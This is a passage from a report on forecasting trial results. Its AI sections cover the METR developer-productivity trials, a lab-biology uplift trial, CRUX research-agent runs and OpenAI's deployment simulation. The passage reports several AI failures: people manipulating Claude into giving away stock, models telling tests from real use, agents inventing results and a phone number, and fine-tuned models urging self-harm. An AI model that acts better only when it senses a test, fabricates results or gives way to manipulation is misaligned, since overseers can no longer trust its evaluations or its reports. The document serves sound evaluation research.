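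$$5 + \frac{0.8 \times 4}{4 + 1}\,(9 - 5) = 7.6$$

and she should offer the programme in B as well. If she believes that the correlation is 0.2, the estimate is 5.6, and she should not. The trial's result is the same in both cases, and the decision for B depends entirely on her judgment of how similar the two corridors are.

#### Two ways to judge similarity

Gechter and colleagues first use what they call a smoothing prior, which assumes that effects in two corridors are more strongly correlated the more similar the corridors are in characteristics such as distance and average household income. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which characteristics to include and how much weight to give each, and with many characteristics that choice can change the results.

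The other way uses an economic model in which a migrant decides how much to work, spend and send home, and sends the money by the cheaper of two routes. Traditional means, such as a friend travelling home, cost more the longer the journey. Mobile money has a fee that does not depend on distance and a hassle cost, which training reduces.

Suppose sending 100 taka with a friend costs a migrant 5 taka in risk and trouble on a short route and 15 on a route three times as long. On either route, mobile money costs her 8 taka before training (a fee of 2 and hassle worth 6) and 4 afterwards. On the short route, training makes her switch to mobile money and saves her 1 taka. On the long route, she was already using it, and training saves her 4. If she has a trusted friend whose help costs 1 taka on the short route and 3 on the long one, training saves her nothing on either. The model therefore predicts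 how the effect of training varies with distance and gives the reason.

The team estimated the model from the original experiment in Bangladesh, which followed 813 pairs of migrants and their families. All the families lived in one district and all the migrants worked in Dhaka, so distance did not vary and the experiment could not test the model's assumption about it. Gechter and colleagues allow for errors in the model by mixing the two priors. They keep the model's predicted effects, and in their preferred version they give the model and the smoothing prior equal weight in setting the correlations between corridors.

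#### The corridors it chooses

The best corridors for a trial were typical ones, in the middle of the range of characteristics, because their results apply to many other corridors. In the census study by Dehejia and colleagues, the best single place to learn about all the others was the United States in 1980, which was also near the middle. A planner who already has trials from typical places and wants to learn how effects vary should look for unusual places.

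A trial is also more useful when it could settle a decision that is in doubt. In Bangladesh, the team calculated that trials in the best pair of corridors would bring more than seven times the benefit of trials in the worst pair. In Pakistan and India, the best pair was only 6% to 8% better. More than half of the benefit in Pakistan came from corridors where the planner could already be at least 75% sure of the right decision. Choosing one corridor at random and applying its result everywhere brought almost no benefit in Bangladesh, because that corridor could easily be unrepresentative.

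The team calculated all these benefits with the same prior it used to choose the corridors, so they show what the method would achieve if the prior is right. The team did not ask a panel of experts for their beliefs about the corridors, though it could have, because a prior can include any belief about how alike two places are. Someone who has worked with migrants on both routes may know that the agents in one town often run out of cash, which neither the model nor the list of characteristics includes. Asking experts how alike two places are would also use their time better than asking them for the effect in each of several hundred corridors.

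### Asking a language model

A language model can forecast a trial's effect in two ways. The user can describe the trial and ask for the expected effect, as in a survey of experts. Alternatively, the user can ask the model to answer as each of many imagined participants, giving each a sex, an age and a political party. Half of them read the treatment message and the others do not. If answers on a scale of support for a policy average 6.1 with the message and 5.8 without it, the forecast effect is 0.3.

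Simulating participants with a language model suits survey experiments, in which the treatment is a text and the outcome is an answer, but is harder to apply to field trials. A model simulating a patient produces only a stated intention, and real people's stated intentions were a poor guide to who got vaccinated in Los Angeles. The simulated participants also need to match the population of the planned experiment. If they have the age and party mix of the United States, the forecast is for the United States, even if the experiment is planned for another country.

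#### Testing for remembered results

The main difficulty in judging language models' forecasts is leakage, which happens when a model's training text includes the result of the trial. The model may then be repeating the result, in which case its score doesn't measure how well it would forecast a new trial. Even partial leakage can produce an impressive score. Suppose a model picks the better of two treatments 60% of the time when it has not seen the result and 100% of the time when it has. If it has seen the results of 30 of 100 trials, it will be right in 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 of them.

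One check is to compare a model's accuracy on trials that became public before its training data ended with its accuracy on later trials. A sharp drop after that date suggests that the model remembered the earlier results. The tester has to use the date when a result first appeared anywhere, which can be years before a journal publishes it. The second button-pressing study circulated in 2019 and the nudge units' results in 2020, but both appeared in journals in 2022. A tester using the journal dates would wrongly count both as new to a model whose training data ended in 2021.

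Unpublished trials are a cleaner test, provided that no summary, talk or registration has revealed the result. Testers can also ask the model to name the study from its description, or to complete a sentence from the abstract, and then exclude the trials it identifies. This check can detect leakage but not rule it out, because a model that fails to name a study may still have been trained on its result. The safest method is to collect the model's forecast before anyone knows the result. The Social Science Prediction Platform already collects people's forecasts this way, and a model that answered the same survey on the same day would have no advantage over them from leakage.

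#### Unfamiliar settings

A model that passes these tests may still do worse in places and for treatments that its training text seldom describes. Passing a test on new trials does not rule this out, because a new trial can involve a familiar population and message. A tester could use the method that Dehejia and colleagues applied to countries, collecting forecasts of one treatment in many places and plotting the error against how much each place differs from those with many published studies. If the error does not rise with that difference, the model is probably using general knowledge that applies across places. If it does rise, a planner in a seldom-studied district has reason to distrust the forecast, even when the model's average score is high.

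Researchers should compare language models with the simple rules too. A model trained on journal articles could easily pick up their exaggerated effects, as human readers do, and then predict effect sizes less accurately than a forecast of zero, even while ranking treatments well. For development trials, the model's average error should also be lower than the 0.17 SD that *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* found for predictions from other studies of the same programme.

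### What experts know that the rivals leave out

An expert forecast that is less accurate than a rule can still be useful if its errors differ from the rule's. Suppose that extrapolation from earlier trials typically misses by 0.17 SD and an expert group by 0.20 SD. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two forecasts typically misses by about 0.13 SD. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best average misses by about 0.17 SD, so consulting the experts adds almost nothing. Experts who have read the same published trials that the statistical model uses are likely to make errors correlated with the model's, so their value lies in what they know from other sources.

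Some of what experts know is how a programme will run. A local official may know that the clinic giving the vaccinations closes at noon, or that another charity already offers the same service. A statistical model can include such facts only if someone has recorded them for every earlier trial, and usually nobody has. Vivalt similarly argues for collecting experts' beliefs because people combine many observations that they would find hard to list. But experts can be wrong about local facts, as those in The Gambia were about the rate of migration, so a planner should check the facts she can.

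Experts can also forecast the effect of a treatment that nobody has tried, whereas extrapolation needs an earlier trial. A forecast of zero is the same for a promising idea and a silly one. The academics' average forecasts for the button-pressing treatments beat the simple rule, so their knowledge of motivation was useful here.

There is less evidence on whether experts can tell which differences between settings matter. In the second button-pressing study, experts correctly predicted that the treatments would rank differently in India, so departing from the full-stability benchmark, which overestimated how similar the ranking would be, improved the forecast there. They also predicted that the treatments would rank differently for men and women, which was wrong, and in that case departing from the benchmark made the forecast worse.

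Most surveys ask experts only for a final number, so they cannot separate what the experts know about the place from what they know about earlier trials. A survey could instead show each expert the prediction from earlier trials, let her change it, and ask which fact about the place led her to do so. Researchers could then score the changes separately. If an expert lowers a prediction of 6 points to 4 because the local clinics are short of staff, and the result is 3, her change has removed two thirds of the error. The planner has also learned to record staffing in the next trial.

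## Forecasts of trials in which people use AI

Language models can also be the treatment in a trial. Researchers let some people use an AI tool, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' performance. Experts forecast the results of at least two such trials run in 2025, one with experienced programmers and one with novices in a biology laboratory. In both, the forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did.

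### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial of programmers run by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task.

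The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to. When they used it, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the strongest available in early 2025.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

$$\ln T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \ln F$$

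where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the time the developer had forecast without AI. Including F corrects for the difficulty of the task. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

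| | Number of people | Average change in time | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 34 | −39% | −56% to −26% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 54 | −38% | −56% to −20% |
| Developers' forecast | 16 | −24% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 16 | −20% | – |
| Result | 16 | +19% | – |

The experts' averages missed the result by almost 60 percentage points, whereas a forecast of no effect would have missed by 19. No machine-learning expert forecast a slowdown, and at least three quarters of the economists expected AI to cut the time by a quarter or more. Sampling error cannot explain the experts' error, because their averages lie more than eight standard errors from the result on the logarithmic scale. The slowdown itself is less certain, because its confidence interval treats the tasks as independent although they came from only 16 people, and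 the lower end of the interval is already close to zero.

The developers were good at judging their tasks relative to one another. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, it didn't slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. A developer could have used these forecasts to decide when not to use AI, even though the forecasts were wrong about its average effect.

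### What the experts were told

The machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies or at universities with strong computer science programmes. The economists were mainly academics and PhD students from leading departments. METR sent both groups a description of the trial while it was still under way, and told them that METR did not yet know the result. The description explained how open-source projects work, what Cursor does, how METR had recruited the developers and how it would assign the tasks. It also listed each project's age, popularity and number of lines of code.

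The forecasters answered with a ratio, the average time without AI divided by the average time with it. The trial's result corresponds to a ratio of about 0.84, and a forecast of a 39% cut in time corresponds to about 1.64. Most forecasters could earn $50 minus $50 times the squared error of their ratio, with a minimum of zero. At least a quarter of each group forecast a cut of more than about 46%, which earned nothing under that rule.

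This was a forecast of a familiar treatment in a new setting. In two earlier trials, programmers finished set exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI. The exercise in the second trial was to write a very basic web server, which is far from ordinary work on an old project. The experts' average forecast of 38% to 39% is about halfway between the two results, as if the setting made no difference. Becker and colleagues report the experts' numbers but not their reasons, so this may be a coincidence.

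To predict the slowdown, experts also had to foresee that the developers would misjudge when AI was helping them. Becker and colleagues count the developers' overoptimism as one cause of the slowdown, since it probably led them to use AI where it made them slower. An expert who assumed that people can tell when a tool is helping would expect them to stop using it when it isn't, and would wrongly conclude that an optional tool could never slow them down.

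### Features of the setting

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence for nine, and evidence against six.

| Explanation with some support | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers were too optimistic about AI | They forecast a 24% saving and still reported 20% afterwards |
| They knew their code very well | An average of five years on the project, and a larger slowdown on tasks they knew best |
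| The projects were large and old | On average 1.1 million lines of code and about ten years of history; developers said AI coped badly with this |
| The AI's output was unreliable | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions |
| Much of what mattered was unwritten | Developers said AI lacked their knowledge of the project |

The evidence on familiarity is the most useful for forecasting because it comes from comparing tasks within the trial. The slowdown was also larger when developers needed little reference material. An assistant that can explain an unfamiliar tool is less useful to someone who could do the task from memory. Familiarity with the code would then be an effect modifier, and a trial of the same tool with newcomers to a project could have a different result.

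The evidence on project size is weaker. Nearly all the projects were large, so the trial could not show what happens in small ones. Becker and colleagues rely instead on developers' comments and comparisons with other studies. They acknowledge that their separate analyses of groups of tasks are also too small to support firm conclusions.

High quality standards probably increased the time developers lost to unreliable suggestions. Other contributors usually review changes to these projects, and three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. Over half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. In the labelled screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but on average this saved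 less time than using AI added.

The trial data count against several simpler objections. The developers mostly used leading models, and the team found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Using the length of the recordings instead of reported times made almost no difference to the result. Lack of practice is harder to rule out. Performance did not improve over the first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI.

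### Developers who would not work without AI

The 19% slowdown applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects. METR (2026) announced in February that the second trial's data did not reliably show the current effect of AI.

By then many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

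A trial can miss most of an effect if developers withhold the tasks on which AI would save the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and that AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving would be 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

The raw results pointed towards a speedup. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks that the true saving was probably larger, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. The announcement gives no expert forecasts for this round, so it does not show whether experts had learned from the first.

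An independent reanalysis of the 2025 data used medical and economic trials to gauge how much results usually vary from study to study. It estimated a 66% to 79% probability that early-2025 AI slowed developers in the average setting. The standard error of β is about 0.08. If true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the same scale, a rough 80% interval for a second trial of the same size runs from 26% less time with AI to 91% more. A speedup in another group of developers, even with the same tools, would therefore not have contradicted the first result.

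Without a clean trial, people have turned to other evidence. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated in July 2026 that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output there, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with him. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although they took longer to finish. The 47% increase could be due to chance, but it shows how code volume can mislead.

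### Novices in a laboratory

The second trial with prior forecasts tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology, which matters because of the fear that AI could help people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

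The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts in the table are medians.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
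|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial team's planning assumption | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though they warn that the groups are small. The ranking depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn, but their forecast of the proportional gain from AI, the smallest of the three, was the closest to the result.

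Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with language models. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out that AI doubled the chance of success. The median forecast of 27% for the AI group was too high, since it would have meant about 21 successes among 77 people. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

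High forecasts also made the trial less able to detect an effect. Its planners assumed success rates of 19% and 40%, for which about 75 people per group is enough. With a two-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the actual 6.6% would require more than 300 people per group.

As in the programming trial, forecasters seem to have focused more on what the models know than on what users would get from them. The models did well on written biology tests, often written by specialists in technical language, but beginners may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

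### Why experience was poor feedback

After weeks of working with and without AI, the developers in METR's trial lowered their estimate of the time it saved them from 24% to 20%. The trial found that AI increased their task completion time by 19%, so their revised estimate was still off by 39 points.

One reason is that a developer does each task only once. Someone who finishes in two hours with AI can only guess how long the task would have taken without it. Tasks also vary so much in length that neither memory nor careful records would tell one person much. The trial had a standard error of 0.08 with 246 tasks. One developer with 15 randomly assigned tasks and the same scatter would have a standard error of about 0.32, almost twice the effect. If AI truly slowed that developer by 19%, perfect records would still show a speedup about 29% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the slowdown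 would take about 400 two-hour tasks, or 20 weeks of full-time work, and the tools may be out of date by then.

Noise alone does not explain so large an error in the average of 16 developers, so something must have made AI seem faster to most of them. Some developers said that working with it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time. The lower effort alone could make the tool worth using, even if it does not save time.

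Experience did change people's minds in the laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped. The groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limits of the models. Participants may have changed their minds because their failures were visible. Laboratory staff tested samples against a fixed standard, so a participant who had followed bad advice could find out within days. Developers eventually finished nearly every task, so they had no sign that they could have finished sooner.

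### Learning from other people's experience

Experts who have not run a trial learn about AI tools largely from what users say. Averaging many users' reports does not remove a bias that all users share, just as averaging forecasts did not remove the experts' shared mistakes in the button-pressing study. The METR trial gives one measurement of this bias. Developers reported that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so they overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

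People reported much larger benefits from AI in 2026. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR considers the effect on the value of their work more relevant than speed, and the median estimates of that effect ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. People may use the time they save on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive display of data that adds little to a project.

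If users still exaggerated by a factor of 1.5, a reported doubling of speed would mean that people worked about a third faster. No one has measured whether the factor has stayed the same, and a figure from 16 developers is a weak basis for correcting other people's estimates. Still, there is a hint in the survey that the bias persists. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was under way, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times. If that gain were all in speed, it would be a 23% saving in time, close to what the trial's developers had believed.

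The people who answer such surveys are also a selected group. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Only seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures of value. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial or because their work differs from other people's.

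Experts seem to revise their views more after seeing a controlled result than AI users do after trying the tools themselves. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the laboratory result and asked them to predict a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The forecasters' median for the AI group was 7%, compared with the 27% they had predicted for 2025, and they expected the rate to rise to 11% by 2030. That may prove too cautious, since they had only one trial with nine successes as evidence and the models were improving quickly. But they treated the result as strong evidence, whereas the developers hardly changed their minds after weeks of doing the work themselves.

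## Forecasts of what AI models and agents will do

In the trials with programmers and laboratory novices, forecasters had to predict how AI would change people's performance. They may also have to predict how the AI system itself will behave, such as whether an agent (a language model that uses software tools to work through many steps) will finish its task and whether it will break rules on the way. Developers test their models before release, but someone then has to judge whether the results will hold in open deployment, where real users give the system real tools.

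### From a test to open deployment

For an agent, open deployment is a target setting, just as a second migration corridor is for a banking programme. Several differences between the test and deployment can be effect modifiers. The developer may have updated the model since the test, and the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) may be different. Users ask for things that the testers did not think of, and some try to trick the system. A run may last for days instead of minutes.

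*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how people manipulated Anthropic's Claude model into giving away stock when the company let it run a small shop in its office. The paper also reports that, in a set of office tasks, the longest jobs agents could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to look at a screen and click than when they worked with text. Standardised tests, or benchmarks, can overstate ability when developers train models on very similar tasks, and understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a puzzle that a website uses to block automated visitors.

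If b is a behaviour, such as breaking a rule, and c stands for the circumstances of use, the transport formula becomes

$$P^*(b) = \sum_c P(b \mid c)\, P^*(c)$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. If 10% of the test tasks are long, the overall rate in the test is 2.9%. If 60% of the tasks in deployment are long, the rate there is 12.4%, although the agent behaves the same way in each kind of task. If the test had only short tasks, the developer could not predict the deployment rate by reweighting the results, because the rate for long tasks would be missing. The rates for each kind of task, P(b | c), are also specific to the model tested, so a new version needs new measurements.

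The formula also requires an agent to behave the same way in tests as in deployment when the circumstances are the same. But models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified records of its own work as tests or real use. The model labelled 99% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, reweighting the test results will not give the right rate for open deployment.

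### Six days on someone else's research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked people for forecasts before testing agents on a long, open-ended task. They gave the agents the central questions of two research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training data. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The study is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests agents on long real-world tasks.

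The first question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors for experiments, and web access.

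Before the runs, twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation or policy filled in a survey. It described the set-up in full but left out the research questions, and asked what leading agents could do as of June 2026. The coauthors gave probabilities for the two measures of success and, for most of the other events, ticked those they expected to find in at least one run.

| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
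|---|---|---|
| The original authors rate the paper a weak accept or better | 30% (median) | No, they gave 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6 |
| Moderate success: a novel, defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer, without a publishable paper | 60% (median) | Partly, through minor findings |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take | 10 of 12 | Yes |
| Getting stuck in a loop of unresolvable errors | 9 of 11 | No |
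| Selective reporting, or trying analyses until one works (p-hacking) | 7 of 11 | No significant reward hacking found |
| Obvious misformatting | 7 of 11 | Yes, both papers broke the page limit |
| Made-up results | 6 of 11 | Five cases, which the main agent caught before the final draft |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | None reported |

The respondents correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Seven of the twelve respondents had also said that if an agent failed to write an acceptable paper, the main cause would be a lack of creativity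 or judgment, and the reviewers made similar complaints.

The forecasts were too pessimistic about engineering. The agents repaired their own computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The only problem they could not solve was a bug in the scaffold, which the team fixed by hand. Under strict scoring, that bug might still partly support the pessimistic forecasts, since it made the session restart 14 times in one run and five times in the other.

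The p-hacking result also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Kirgis and colleagues defined it as hiding or misrepresenting work to make a paper look better. The agents tended to do the reverse, starting with appealing claims and dropping them when the evidence was weak. Some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was a similar fault, and David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wrote that its results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". The 60% forecast of moderate success is also hard to score. Both authors praised the agents' literature reviews and found some minor results relevant, but neither agent had answered its question. The squared error of the forecast is 0.16 if this counts as moderate success and 0.36 if it doesn't.

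### What two rejections can show

A median forecast of 30% may look like good judgment after two papers are rejected. If each paper independently has a chance p of success, the chance that both fail is (1 − p)².

| Forecast of success for each paper | Chance of two rejections if the forecast is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 95% | 0.25% |

The twelve respondents' forecasts ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Two rejections are 1.7 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 30%, which is weak evidence for the lower figure. Even if the true chance were 60%, two rejections would happen about one time in six. Only the respondent who gave 95% did clearly badly, and the results can hardly separate the other eleven.

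The two outcomes were probably not independent, because the same model used the same scaffold both times. If the papers always succeeded or failed together, the chance of two rejections would be 70% under the 30% forecast and 90% under the 10% forecast. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures. This makes it less likely that a fault in the first scaffold caused them, but it adds little evidence for scoring the forecasts, since the question was the same.

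A 30% forecast would look implausible at the usual 5% level only after nine independent rejections in a row. Checking that papers with a 30% forecast succeed between 20% and 40% of the time would take about 80 papers. Each paper costs thousands of dollars and takes days of an expert's attention, so the team studied only two.

The ticked boxes cover more outcomes but give no probabilities. They can be scored by treating the share of people who expected an event as a forecast, as Gordon and colleagues did with replication surveys. For the five events with a fairly clear result (shortcuts, error loops, p-hacking, misformatting and catastrophic actions), the Brier score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. Five events from two runs are too few to tell how much the group knew.

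Two of the twelve forecasters, Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, also co-wrote the personality paper and reviewed the agent's version of it. Forecasters who help decide the outcome can unintentionally favour their own predictions. This is a small worry here because both papers were weak, but it would matter for a borderline paper. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they published the reviews and survey answers so that others can check their reading. The results describe agents of mid-2026, and the team plans more runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

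When asked whether a better scaffold for current models could have prevented a failure to reach even moderate success, three respondents said yes and eight said maybe. The "maybe" answers were hard to prove wrong, because those forecasters could blame the scaffold for any failure while still crediting the model with any success.

#### The earlier run

Kapoor and colleagues report no forecasts made before the first CRUX run, so readers cannot tell whether its success surprised the people who designed it. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form.

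That gap matters for the second study, where a similar set-up failed. Someone who used the app result to predict how agents would do on the research papers would have been too optimistic, even though both were long tasks with real tools. The app had a fixed goal and a checklist of steps, while the research agents had to notice that an approach had failed and think of another. Forecasts for both tasks from the same people would have shown whether they expected the difference in results.

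### A result that experts had not expected

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure computer code, also behaved badly on unrelated topics. For instance, the models encouraged users to harm themselves or said that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. They surveyed experts before publishing, and according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, the answers showed that the result was highly unexpected.

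The experts knew how fine-tuning works, but they failed to predict how a narrow change would affect a model's behaviour in other areas, which is the kind of prediction that matters most for safety testing. The survey took place before publication, which prevented hindsight bias.

But one such survey can't show how often experts are surprised. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 fine-tuning experiments, and experts would have predicted 45 of the results correctly. If the laboratory surveys them only about the other five, because those results look odd, the experts will seem to be wrong every time, although they are right 90% of the time. Economists create the same distortion on the Social Science Prediction Platform when they post a study because they expect others to misjudge it.

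Later work supports the finding but suggests that the size of the effect is hard to forecast. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, though researchers still disagree about why it happens. Re-scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured amount of misalignment, so a forecast that "20% of answers will be misaligned" could be right or wrong depending on the judge. Forecasters can more usefully predict whether the effect will appear at all and which training data will produce more of it.

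In the CRUX study, the agent working on personality found that training a model only on a misaligned style did not make it misbehave more broadly. Africa called this significant because it contradicted what people now expect from emergent misalignment, though he said it would have been the default expectation before the 2025 paper. He also thought the agent's training data were too small and poorly chosen to produce such effects reliably, so the failure to find them is weak evidence against them.

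Few other safety results come with a record of what people expected. Exceptions include the biology trial in the previous section and the GPT-5.4 results described below, for which OpenAI predicted no common new kind of misbehaviour.

### Capabilities and their use

Forecasts of what AI can do have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey for the biology trial, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the METR trial of programmers, however, experts expected AI to save a lot of time, and it slowed the programmers down.

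Developers can train models directly for a benchmark, so a forecaster who thinks of general ability may underestimate the score. The same forecaster may overestimate the effect on a real project, where much of what matters is not written down. Kapoor and colleagues cite work showing that agents' average accuracy has improved much faster than their reliability.

A planner therefore cannot fix both errors with one correction. The CRUX survey included both kinds of question. Respondents were too pessimistic about whether the agents could do the engineering, which resembles what benchmarks test, but the 30% chance they gave of a publishable paper was not obviously too low.

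### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can measure what the next one is likely to do, without asking anyone to guess. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, strip out identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
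2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, using an automated audit.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

This is the transport formula at work. The forecast for a misbehaviour b is

$$\hat r = \sum_h P_{\text{old}}(h)\, P_{\text{new}}(b \mid h)$$

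where h is the opening of a conversation, P_old(h) is how often that opening occurred with the old model, and P_new(b | h) is the chance that the new model responds to it with the misbehaviour. The forecast can go wrong if people start different conversations after the release, or if the new model responds differently in the simulation than in the live product.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some are forbidden content, such as hate or advice on violence, and others are acts, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. The main test was GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for five of its categories.

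| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |

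Over three releases, the forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates and correlated with them at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that correlation takes little forecasting skill, because sexual content is always far more common than extremism, and anyone who knew the old rates would predict that.

#### Two baselines

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other predictions. For the first, they converted GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's existing safety tests into predicted rates, using the relationship between test results and real rates for earlier models. These tests use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For the second, they assumed that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

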